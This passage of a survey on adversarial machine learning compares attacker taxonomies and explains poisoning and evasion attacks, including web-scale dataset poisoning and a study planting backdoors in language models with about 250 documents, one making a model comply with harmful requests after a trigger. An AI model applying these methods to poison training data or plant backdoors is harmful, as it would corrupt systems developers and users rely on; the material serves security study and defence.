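One paper can also belong in several rows. Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial examples, and the examples fooled both the model they were designed for and a different model in a phone app. The first result belongs with the white-box attacks and the second with the black-box attacks.

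Eight of the 18 cells in this condensed grid are empty, for more than one reason. Papernot and colleagues leave the white-box cell for copying the model empty because an attacker who already has the parameters has nothing left to copy. This is true of an attacker with full knowledge, but they also count as white-box an attacker who knows only the architecture and would still have the parameters to steal.

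Most of the other empty cells mean only that the survey cites no such attack. Papernot and colleagues say that they could not cover all the literature, and they wrote in 2018. The grid does not rule out that an attacker limited to a door camera could learn about the faces in the training data, though the attempt would be slow because the attacker sees only whether the door opens. A defender should be equally careful with a full cell, because it shows only that somebody succeeded against some model, which may have little in common with the defender's own.

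The grid also has no row for an attacker who can see the model's outputs but cannot choose its inputs, such as someone who reads the labels a platform puts on other people's posts.

### Finer descriptions of knowledge

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" have caused much confusion. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has any information about the model or its original training data, yet their grid includes a black-box row for attackers who have training data. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and call everything between that and minimal knowledge "gray-box". An attacker who knows only the architecture is white-box in Papernot and colleagues' 2018 framework and gray-box in Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 framework.

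Researchers also disagree about what "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" mean. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Their examples, shown on a poster by Apruzzese and colleagues, include a paper by Shan and colleagues in which a "white-box" attacker knows the architecture and parameters but not the training data. Hui and colleagues call nearly the same attacker "gray-box". Co and colleagues deny their "black-box" attacker any substitute dataset, while Suya and colleagues allow theirs to train local models on similar data. A defence that stops "black-box attacks" in one of these papers may therefore not stop the attacker with the same name in another.

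Suciu and colleagues replace the single scale with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which of the model's input features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may or may not match the victim's.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

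They give the example of a commercial malware detector with a published architecture and private training data. Some of its features are known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are secret, such as each file's reputation score. In FAIL terms, the attacker knows the algorithm, some of the features and perhaps none of the training instances, so neither "white-box" nor "black-box" is a useful description. The attacker has leverage over the program's contents but presumably little over its reputation.

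Each gap in knowledge causes a different problem for an attacker who prepares the attack on a surrogate model. If some features are unknown, the surrogate only approximates the real model. If the surrogate is trained on different instances, it may have weak spots that the victim's model lacks, in which case the attacker will overestimate how well the attack will work. Even an attacker who knows everything can fail if their leverage is limited, because the features they cannot change may cancel the effect of those they can.

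Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to check earlier papers for unstated assumptions. For example, Carlini and colleagues specify that the attacker in their well-known attack knows the model and its parameters. The attack does not use the training set, so the instances dimension does not apply. But the paper does not discuss what the attacker knows about the features. This omission is serious for anyone who wants to apply the result to malware, though it matters much less for images, because their features are the pixels.

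For predictive systems, which classify or forecast rather than generate text or images, the NIST taxonomy uses three attacker goals. It has only three because it treats confidentiality as part of privacy, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the field's usual practice. Copying a model is therefore a privacy attack, even if the model contains no personal data. The taxonomy also lists six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of the inputs at inference, control of the source code, query access, and a "label limit". The last is a restriction on attackers who can add training records but cannot decide how the victim labels them. Knowledge is a separate dimension with the three levels already mentioned.

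A list, unlike a ranking, lets the analyst combine capabilities. For example, a backdoor attack normally needs control of the training data to plant the behaviour and control of an input at inference to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as the only kind of attack in the literature that needs both. They add that an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when the victim outsources training.

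### One attack under three schemes

Applying all three schemes to the same attack shows how they differ. Suciu and colleagues devised a poisoning attack called StingRay. In one of their examples, the attacker has a malicious Android app that a detector would catch. The attacker adds a few of its features to similar harmless apps and gets these altered apps, which an antivirus service labels harmless, into the training set. The trained detector then lets the malicious app through.

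| | Papernot and colleagues (2018) | FAIL | NIST (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity | Outside the four dimensions | Integrity violation |
| Power over training data | Injection | Leverage over some features of the added apps | Training data control |
| Power over labels | No separate level | Outside the four dimensions | Label limit |
| Knowledge | Reads some training data | Features, algorithm and instances, each to a stated degree | Grey-box |
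| Name of the attack | Poisoning | None | Both targeted and clean-label poisoning |

The most important disagreement concerns labels. It is essential to StingRay that the attacker cannot choose them and so has to use apps that really look harmless. The NIST taxonomy records this directly. Suciu and colleagues state it as a condition of the attack, but the four FAIL values alone do not show it. The 2018 ranking puts an attacker who injects correctly labelled apps at the same level as one who injects malware marked "harmless", although the second has a far easier job. The 2018 paper separates attacks that change labels from attacks that change inputs, but it assumes that an attacker who changes inputs can change labels as well.

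FAIL describes an attacker's knowledge more precisely than NIST's scheme does. If the company keeps 30 of the detector's features secret, NIST's scheme still classes the attack as grey-box. With FAIL, a researcher can rerun the attack without knowledge of those 30 features and measure how much harder it has become.

The three schemes also handle a change of goal differently. If the attacker wants the detector to block a competitor's harmless app, the method and all four FAIL values stay the same. In the other two schemes, the goal is still integrity because the detector works normally for everyone else, but the competitor would reasonably say that the attacker had made their app unavailable. As with the stopped car, the choice between integrity and availability depends on which system the analyst is considering.

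The NIST list is probably the most convenient for a first threat model, because its capabilities correspond to things a company can check, such as who can change the source code. FAIL takes more work but is worth it when the company's protection depends on keeping something secret.

### How realistic the assumed attackers are

All these schemes describe attackers that researchers can imagine. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at what real attackers do. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, they found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning model to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which staff had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. In a small sample of the rest,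 the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

This is good evidence that simple methods work against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. A gradient-based attack uses the model's parameters to calculate which small changes to an input will alter the output most. If it succeeds completely, the detector will classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page will not be among the 9,000 uncertain cases. A finished page also doesn't show how its author arrived at it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

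Their other two cases concern the effort and money an attack takes. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, some of which did not use machine learning, and an attacker had to get past all of them. The early layers blocked anyone who sent large numbers of probes, and the system delayed its verdicts, so an attacker could learn little from each attempt. The other case was a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by its number of queries, which would favour the winners' attack, but a criminal who pays people by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's. Only three of the 88 papers gave any cost in money, and none of them counted human labour.

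Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in one of their projects (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). The table gives the share of respondents whose answers matched the access each attack needs.

| Attack | What outsiders must be able to reach | Share of respondents |
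|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The inputs, without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through the training data | The training data and the inputs | 4.7% |
| Model extraction | The inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

Every kind of attack was possible in at least one case, but white-box evasion was only about one-eighth as common as black-box evasion. In about 10% of cases, outsiders could see outputs but not submit inputs, a type of attacker the 2018 grid omits. Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see outputs. An attacker facing such a system has to prepare the attack elsewhere, without knowing whether it will work on the target.

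Grosse and colleagues also found that researchers overestimate how much data attackers can alter and how many queries they can send. Of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. Respondents tended to use either much more public data or none. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, 13% set a higher limit, and about 16% set no limit, but the attacks in 35 of 40 papers on model extraction needed at least 100 queries.

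The mismatch in queries is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where there is no limit. In total, about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries. For poisoning, one attacker could change at most the public share of the data, so the real gap may be larger.

These figures cover only the access that respondents knew about and allowed, which leaves out theft, reverse engineering and dishonest employees. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, and 70 of the 271 did not finish the questionnaire. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that formula assumes a random sample. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey gives little idea of access to systems built on someone else's language model. Companies whose staff knew more about AI security did not give outsiders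 any less access, a result that is relevant to today's systems if it still holds. Other considerations, perhaps the business model, seem to determine who gets access to what.

More recent papers continue the argument, mainly about intrusion detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states its conclusion in its title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that real attackers lack access to a deployed detector's gradients. It adds that these systems are not built for outsiders to query and that their features constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. On this view, the practical threat comes from simple changes made blindly. The paper relies on work by Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim about real attackers, not on new observations of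 their behaviour.

Papernot and colleagues had made nearly the opposite assumption about queries, that an intruder can often observe how a detector responds to events on the network. Either assumption can be right, depending on the detector. An intruder can learn which packets to avoid if the detector cuts a connection within seconds, but learns nothing if it only writes an alert for an analyst to read later.

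*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a different reply. It accepts that attackers may not use gradients, but notes that they could use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping the ones that help. In the paper's own attack, the gradient mainly shows where to look, and the paper assumes that a fuzzing attacker would follow the same procedure but choose candidates at random. This seems a fair way to read many white-box experiments. A gradient lets the researcher find out quickly whether a damaging input exists, and an attacker without gradients might find the same input more slowly. The difference in speed matters, but the paper's assumption doesn't establish how large it is.

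### Kerckhoffs's principle

Defenders also have a reason to assume a strong attacker even if nobody has met one. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Papernot and colleagues cite this principle against a proposal by Barreno and colleagues to keep some training data or details of the model secret. Secrets get out, and a defence that depends on one may fail suddenly and without the defender noticing.

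The principle does not apply perfectly to models, because they have no real equivalent of a key. A key is short and quick to replace. A model's parameters come closest, but replacing them means retraining the model, and every answer to a query reveals a little about them. Companies also put compressed models on customers' phones, and Papernot and colleagues note that reverse engineering may then give an attacker white-box access.

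An attacker can sometimes succeed without useful gradients from the target model. Several early defences made a model's gradients useless to an attacker without correcting its underlying mistakes. Papernot and colleagues explain that an attacker can train a surrogate model, which still has useful gradients, and use it to find adversarial examples that also fool the defended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports getting around seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still described many defences as empirical and possibly vulnerable to new attack techniques.

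A white-box attacker ranks above a black-box attacker with the same access because it can do everything the black-box attacker can, including training a surrogate. But a particular attack that uses white-box knowledge may fail where a black-box attack succeeds. Testing a defence only with attacks that use the model's own gradients therefore doesn't cover everything a white-box attacker can do.

Apruzzese and colleagues are less strict about secrecy and see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Suciu and colleagues provide some support for this view, finding that an existing evasion attack became less effective when the attacker lacked several kinds of knowledge at once. Security companies already hide features for this reason. But Suciu and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to change a secret feature indirectly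 or find a substitute for it.

Secrecy is therefore useful as long as the defender knows how much depends on it. A company that hides some of its detector's features can test the detector by attacking it twice, first with those features hidden and then with all of them revealed. If the attack succeeds only when the features are revealed, the company is relying on secrecy and needs a plan in case an employee takes the list of features to a competitor.

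## Attacks on the training data

Secrecy also helps somewhat against poisoning. Papernot and colleagues observe that attacks on training almost always require some knowledge of the learning procedure, because the attacker must predict how the corrupted records will affect training. Attackers also need a way to change the data. Some can change only the labels, while others can add records, alter stored ones, or tamper with the raw material before the developer's software processes it.

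### From labels to raw data

The simplest attack on labels is to flip them at random. Biggio and colleagues tried this on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They had to flip about 40% of the training labels to degrade the model, close to the 50% at which binary labels carry no information. They did comparable damage with about 30% by starting with examples that the model classified confidently. Papernot and colleagues, who report both figures, add that choosing labels this way takes a lot of computing, because the attacker trains a new model to measure the damage from each candidate flip. They also consider it unclear whether random flips would work with more than two classes.

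In a malware dataset the size of EMBER2024, 30% of the labels would cover nearly a million files. Results for attacks on that many labels are now mainly of historical interest. Experiments on language models in 2025 showed that attackers with narrower aims need to poison far fewer records.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot reach the stored training data but can supply new records. Their example is malware collections, which take in samples from websites and from honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks). Someone other than the attacker may choose the labels, as in the StingRay attack. Some systems use no labels at all. For example, if a security company groups malware into families by behaviour, an attacker can write programs whose behaviour falls between two families, and enough of them in the collection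 will close the gap.

An attacker who can overwrite stored records has more effect with each change than one who can only add records, because overwriting also removes a legitimate record. Mei and colleagues devised a method that searches for the most effective changes to a training set while limiting either the number of changes or their total size.

An attacker without access to the processed records has to work through the software that produces them. Perdisci and colleagues did this to Polygraph, a program that generated signatures for computer worms from their network traffic. Polygraph cut the traffic into short strings and looked for those typical of the worm. Perdisci and colleagues mixed noise into the worm's traffic, so that Polygraph built its signatures from strings the worm did not need. The noise also shifted the threshold at which Polygraph classified traffic as a worm. This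 attack required less access than editing the dataset, but the attacker had to understand the pre-processing as well as the learning algorithm.

### Choosing the poison

Suppose an attacker can insert k records and wants the k that do the most damage. The records have no effect until the defender trains on them, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem with another inside it:

max over P of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈V ℓ(h_θ*(x), y),

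where θ* = argmin over θ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∈T∪P ℓ(h_θ(x), y).

In the second line, the defender, who cannot tell the clean training data T from the poison P, finds the parameters θ* that minimise the loss on both together. In the first line, the attacker chooses P to maximise the loss of the model with parameters θ* on V, a set of inputs the attacker cares about. P can contain at most k records, and each must be something the attacker could submit, such as a working program.

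To solve this by gradient ascent, the attacker starts with some guess at P and repeatedly moves each poisoned record x_p a little in the direction that raises the loss L on V. By the chain rule, that direction is

dL/dx_p = (∂L/∂θ*) · (∂θ*/∂x_p).

The first factor is how the loss on V changes with the parameters, which is easy to compute. The second is how the trained parameters would change if the poisoned record were altered slightly. Measuring this by retraining the model after every small alteration is far too slow.

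Biggio and colleagues avoided retraining by attacking support vector machines, in which a few training examples, the support vectors, fix the boundary between the classes. They assumed that inserting the poison does not change which examples are support vectors, which gave them a formula for the model's error. Mei and colleagues used a more general shortcut. They replaced the defender's problem with the mathematical conditions that hold at its solution, the simplest being that the gradient of the training loss is zero. This leaves a single optimization problem with an equation as a constraint. Papernot and colleagues note that this approach requires a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) and continuous features. The loss of a deep neural network is generally not convex, and many features of program files are not continuous, so neither method carries over directly.

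### A detector with a running mean

For one simple detector, the attacker can work out the best poisoning attack by hand. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies a detector that keeps the mean c of past network data and raises an alarm at any point further than r from c. It updates c with each point it accepts and ignores the rest. The attacker wants it to accept a point A that is currently too far from c. They know c and r and can send new points, but cannot alter old ones.

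The best point to send lies exactly at distance r from the mean, in the direction of A. The detector would reject anything further out, and anything closer would pull the mean less. Suppose the detector starts with 100 clean points and r = 1. If it keeps every point, the first insertion moves the mean by 1/101, the second by 1/102, and so on. After i insertions the mean has moved by

1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/100).

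To move the centre by 2 units, the attacker therefore needs i ≥ 100(e² − 1), or at least 639 points. (Summing the fractions directly gives 643, so the bound is close.) The detector will then accept points up to 3 units from the original centre in that direction.

Now suppose the detector gives each new point a fixed weight, so the mean always moves 1/100 of the way towards it. Each insertion then shifts the mean by 1/100, however many came before, and 200 insertions are enough.

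| Distance to move the mean | Insertions if the detector keeps all points (at least) | Insertions at a fixed weight of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 | 14,742 | 500 |

If an anomaly detector keeps all its past training data, the work an attacker needs to shift its model of normal traffic grows exponentially with the distance of the shift, as Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006. If the detector discards old data, the work grows only in proportion to the distance. Keeping all the data therefore makes the attack harder, but as Kloft and Laskov point out, such a detector can hardly adapt when normal traffic changes.

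They also examined detectors that keep 100 points and discard one whenever a new one arrives. Discarding the oldest point or a random one was no safer than the fixed weight. Discarding the stored point most similar to the new one keeps the collection varied, but in simulations the attack still progressed at a steady rate, and when the data had many dimensions it progressed faster than against the fixed weight.

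The update rule is therefore itself a weak point. The detectors in the table start with the same data and threshold, so they would give the same answers on the first day. A defender could not learn from any accuracy test that one of them takes almost thirty times as much poison to move by 5.

So far the attacker has supplied every new point, but in practice honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the mean back. In a preprint with the same title, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated that, at a fixed weight, the expected displacement levels off at ν/(1 − ν) when the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the points. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the mean by only about 0.11 on average, however long they persist, and would need two-thirds of the traffic to move it by 2. The result depends on the simplifying assumption that the detector accepts all honest points, even after the mean has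 moved away from them.

### The Kearns and Li bound

In 1993 Kearns and Li proved a general limit on how much corrupted data a learner can withstand. As Papernot and colleagues state it, no algorithm can be sure of an error rate of ε or less unless the fraction β of the training data that the attacker controls satisfies

β ≤ ε/(1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10%, this gives 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

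An example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose a training set has 1,000 honest examples and 100 of them are installers, so that installers make up 10% of ordinary files. The attacker adds 100 copies of these installers with the opposite label, which brings the total to 1,100 examples, 100 of them the attacker's. The training data now contains 100 installers with each label, and the learning algorithm has no way to distinguish the honest ones. If it picks the wrong label, the model will misclassify every installer, and so 10% of ordinary files.

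The bound limits how much poison even the best possible algorithm can tolerate. Kearns and Li assume an attacker who places every corrupted example where it does the most damage. An actual algorithm may fail with much less poison than the bound allows, or tolerate much more if the attacker places it poorly, which is why Biggio and colleagues could flip nearly 40% of labels at random before doing serious damage.

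The bound also covers only the overall error rate, which many attackers do not want to raise. An attacker who makes a detector wrong about 10% of ordinary files will probably be noticed, because the company will see the drop on any clean test set. A targeted attack makes the model get one or a few chosen inputs wrong. A backdoor attack makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase. Both can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. In the two-level problem above, the attacker selects between these aims by choosing V, which can be ordinary test data, a single file, or a set of inputs containing the trigger. Attackers can also poison data so that the model leaks more about other people's records, or plant a backdoor by tampering with the finished model file.

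### Poisoning data from the web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider would do it.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view" poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, which is about 40,000 pictures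 for LAION-400M.

Researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. To test whether poisoning a tiny share of a dataset would matter, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, left the captions unchanged, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model assign a chosen picture to the wrong category 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

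A second attack, "frontrunning", relies on timing. Developers train language models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. The snapshot program visits the articles in a fixed order at a predictable speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, usually to within about 30 minutes, when it would reach a given article. An attacker who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer later removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They made no edits to test this, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined.

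Neither attack takes much skill. Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that someone had already tried the first attack and found none, although one repurchased domain was serving advertisements.

### A near-constant number of documents

Many people expected larger language models to be harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

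The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

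Souly and colleagues began each poisoned document with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

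The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this made no appreciable difference to the attack's success.

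They found much the same with other behaviours. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and little on the share of poisoned data, which they varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

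These experiments fall well short of showing that a real attack would work. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that commercial models get afterwards, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The behaviours tested were also simple, and a backdoor that makes a model sabotage a long task might take more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the number of documents needed is nearly constant is an extrapolation for larger models.

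The attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data, but work by Carlini and colleagues suggests that this is the easier part. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia, which has more than six million. Even a thousandth of that share would be about 400 articles.

### Counts and fractions

A successful attack with 0.00016% of the data is consistent with Kearns and Li's bound, even though the bound allows for far more corruption. The bound gives the most corruption that any learner could withstand, and a particular learner may fail with less. It also concerns errors on ordinary inputs. Ordinary text practically never contains the trigger, so a model can have a perfect backdoor and an unchanged error rate.

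The installer example shows why the amounts of poison needed differ so much. The attacker there had to match 100 honest examples of the same kind, and would have needed ten times as much poison if there had been ten times as much honest data. When an attack uses a trigger that no honest document contains, the attacker has nothing to match. They only have to supply enough examples for the model to learn the association, and that number need not grow with the rest of the data. Poisoning a running mean is like the installer case, because every honest point pulls the mean back.

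A threat model for poisoning may therefore have to state the attacker's capability both as a count and as a fraction. For Souly and colleagues' smallest model, 0.1% of the training tokens is about 7,000 documents of the length they used, and for their largest it is about 155,000, but the attack takes 250 in both cases. A developer who planned only for an attacker with 0.1% of the tokens might reasonably conclude that nobody could plant 155,000 documents, and so dismiss a backdoor attack that needs far fewer. A count alone can also mislead, since 250 wrong labels among three million would scarcely affect a malware detector's overall accuracy.

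### Defences and the attackers they assume

A developer can record each item's source and its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset maintainers publish a hash for every picture so users can discard pictures that no longer match. Six datasets now do this, but three others that appeared after their paper's first release did not include hashes.

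This defence stops an outsider who changes a picture after the maintainer has listed it. It assumes that the picture was clean when it was listed and that everyone who maintains or downloads the dataset is honest. It can also remove much of the dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals exactly. Websites had probably just resized or re-encoded most of the others, but a strict check would reject them all. A looser fingerprint that tolerates such changes would keep more pictures, but attackers can design pictures to match it.

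Carlini and colleagues suggested holding back each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that moderators undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. This defence depends on moderators recognising the edits as malicious, and it leaves articles that few people watch more exposed. A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare with and nobody to review the changes.

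Other defences look at the data itself. Steinhardt and colleagues proposed removing outliers (records that lie too far from the rest) before training. According to Papernot and colleagues, most defences of this period relied on poison looking different from ordinary data. An attacker who knows the rule can make poison that passes it, as the attacker facing the running mean does by sending points exactly at the edge of what the detector accepts. A filter for gibberish might well catch the documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, but documents that switch to fluent German would be harder to tell from ordinary web pages.

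Robust statistics keeps suspicious records in the data but limits their influence on the result. If nine measurements are 1 and an attacker adds a tenth of 1,000, the mean jumps to about 101 while the median stays at 1. Rubinstein and colleagues applied this idea to the kind of traffic detector that is vulnerable to boiling-frog poisoning. Their version replaces variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure of spread that such values barely affect. Robust statistics assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the data and tries to shift a summary of the whole. That assumption fits attacks on overall accuracy, but the approach offers less protection against a backdoor, which the attacker plants where there is no honest data to summarise.

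Kloft and Laskov considered a different limit, which stops updates to the running mean when false alarms become too frequent. As the mean drifts towards the attacker's point, the detector starts to reject legitimate traffic, and the resulting false alarms reveal the attack. They found that this limit makes the attack much less effective, but it requires somebody to check which alarms are false.

Partitioned training with voting defends against poisoning without assuming what the poisoned records look like. The developer divides the training data into, say, 100 separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every input. If each record belongs to exactly one part, changing it can affect only one model. Suppose 70 models classify a file as malicious and 30 as harmless. Each vote the attacker flips shrinks the lead of 40 by 2, so it takes at least 20 changed records to force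 a tie. With 19 or fewer, the verdict on this file stays the same, whatever the attacker writes in the records and however much they know.

This guarantee is a count of the changed records that the vote can tolerate. The count is specific to each input, and a file with a vote of 52 to 48 has almost no protection. The count also depends on how the developer assigns records to parts. If a record's content determines its part, a changed record can move to another part, which affects two models and halves the tolerance. The threat model excludes attackers who can alter the training code, because all 100 models use the same code.

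The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. That may be acceptable for a malware detector trained on millions of files. But to withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning side would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 separately trained models. Hardly any developer could afford to train that many large language models.

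## Manipulated inputs to a trained model

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still try evasion, usually by altering an input that the model gets right. NIST (2025) traces such attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks for recognising images were also vulnerable, even to alterations too small for a person to see. They coined the term "adversarial example" for these altered inputs.

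### The search as an optimisation problem

Take an input x that the model h classifies correctly and a wrong label l that the attacker would prefer. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that produces this label:

min over r of ‖r‖, subject to h(x + r) = l, where x + r must still be a valid input.

For an image, "valid" means that every pixel value stays between black and white. An attacker who doesn't mind which mistake the model makes can replace the condition with h(x + r) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. This is easier to meet. Many later papers limit the size of the change instead and look for the greatest damage within that limit:

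max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + r), y).

This is again the worst loss over the set A of inputs the attacker can choose, where A now contains every input within a distance ε of x.

There are several ways to measure the size of r, and each describes a different attacker. A limit of ε on the max norm lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε. Another measure counts the changed features, regardless of how much each one changes. In their 2018 version, Papernot and colleagues report an attack on images of handwritten digits that altered 4% of the features on average and made the model read a chosen wrong digit 97% of the time. They argue that counting suits malware better because its author can change a few features more easily than adjust all of them slightly.

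A deep network's loss has many separate peaks, so an attacker can rarely be sure of having found the worst r. Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser, which was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h_θ(x), y)).

The gradient ∇ₓℓ has one entry for each feature, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. The attacker therefore moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Developers already compute gradients with respect to θ to train a network, and the same procedure needs little extra computation to give the gradient with respect to x.

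If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the most damaging change within the max-norm limit. Real losses curve, so later attacks repeat the calculation. Projected gradient descent, for example, takes a small step, moves any feature that has passed the limit back to it, and calculates a new gradient from there.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and together they raise it by 1, which is enough to move an input's score from −0.5 to 0.5, across a threshold at zero.

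With n features and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. The number of features matters because the limit ε applies to each one separately, while the effects accumulate. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out:

| Number of features | Movement of the score under attack | Typical movement under random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.3 |

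A developer who tests a model by adding random noise will learn little about how it handles an attack. Training on noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes, and the networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the adversarial examples.

Without any such training, a network of this kind misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Comparable networks misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits. The attack changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. On photographs, a change about as large as the smallest difference in pixel value that an ordinary image file can store could alter the classification. These 2014 figures are dated, since they describe small networks and a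 one-step attack, but in 2025 NIST still described adversarial examples as widespread across model architectures and applications, with attacks on speech, video and text as well as images.

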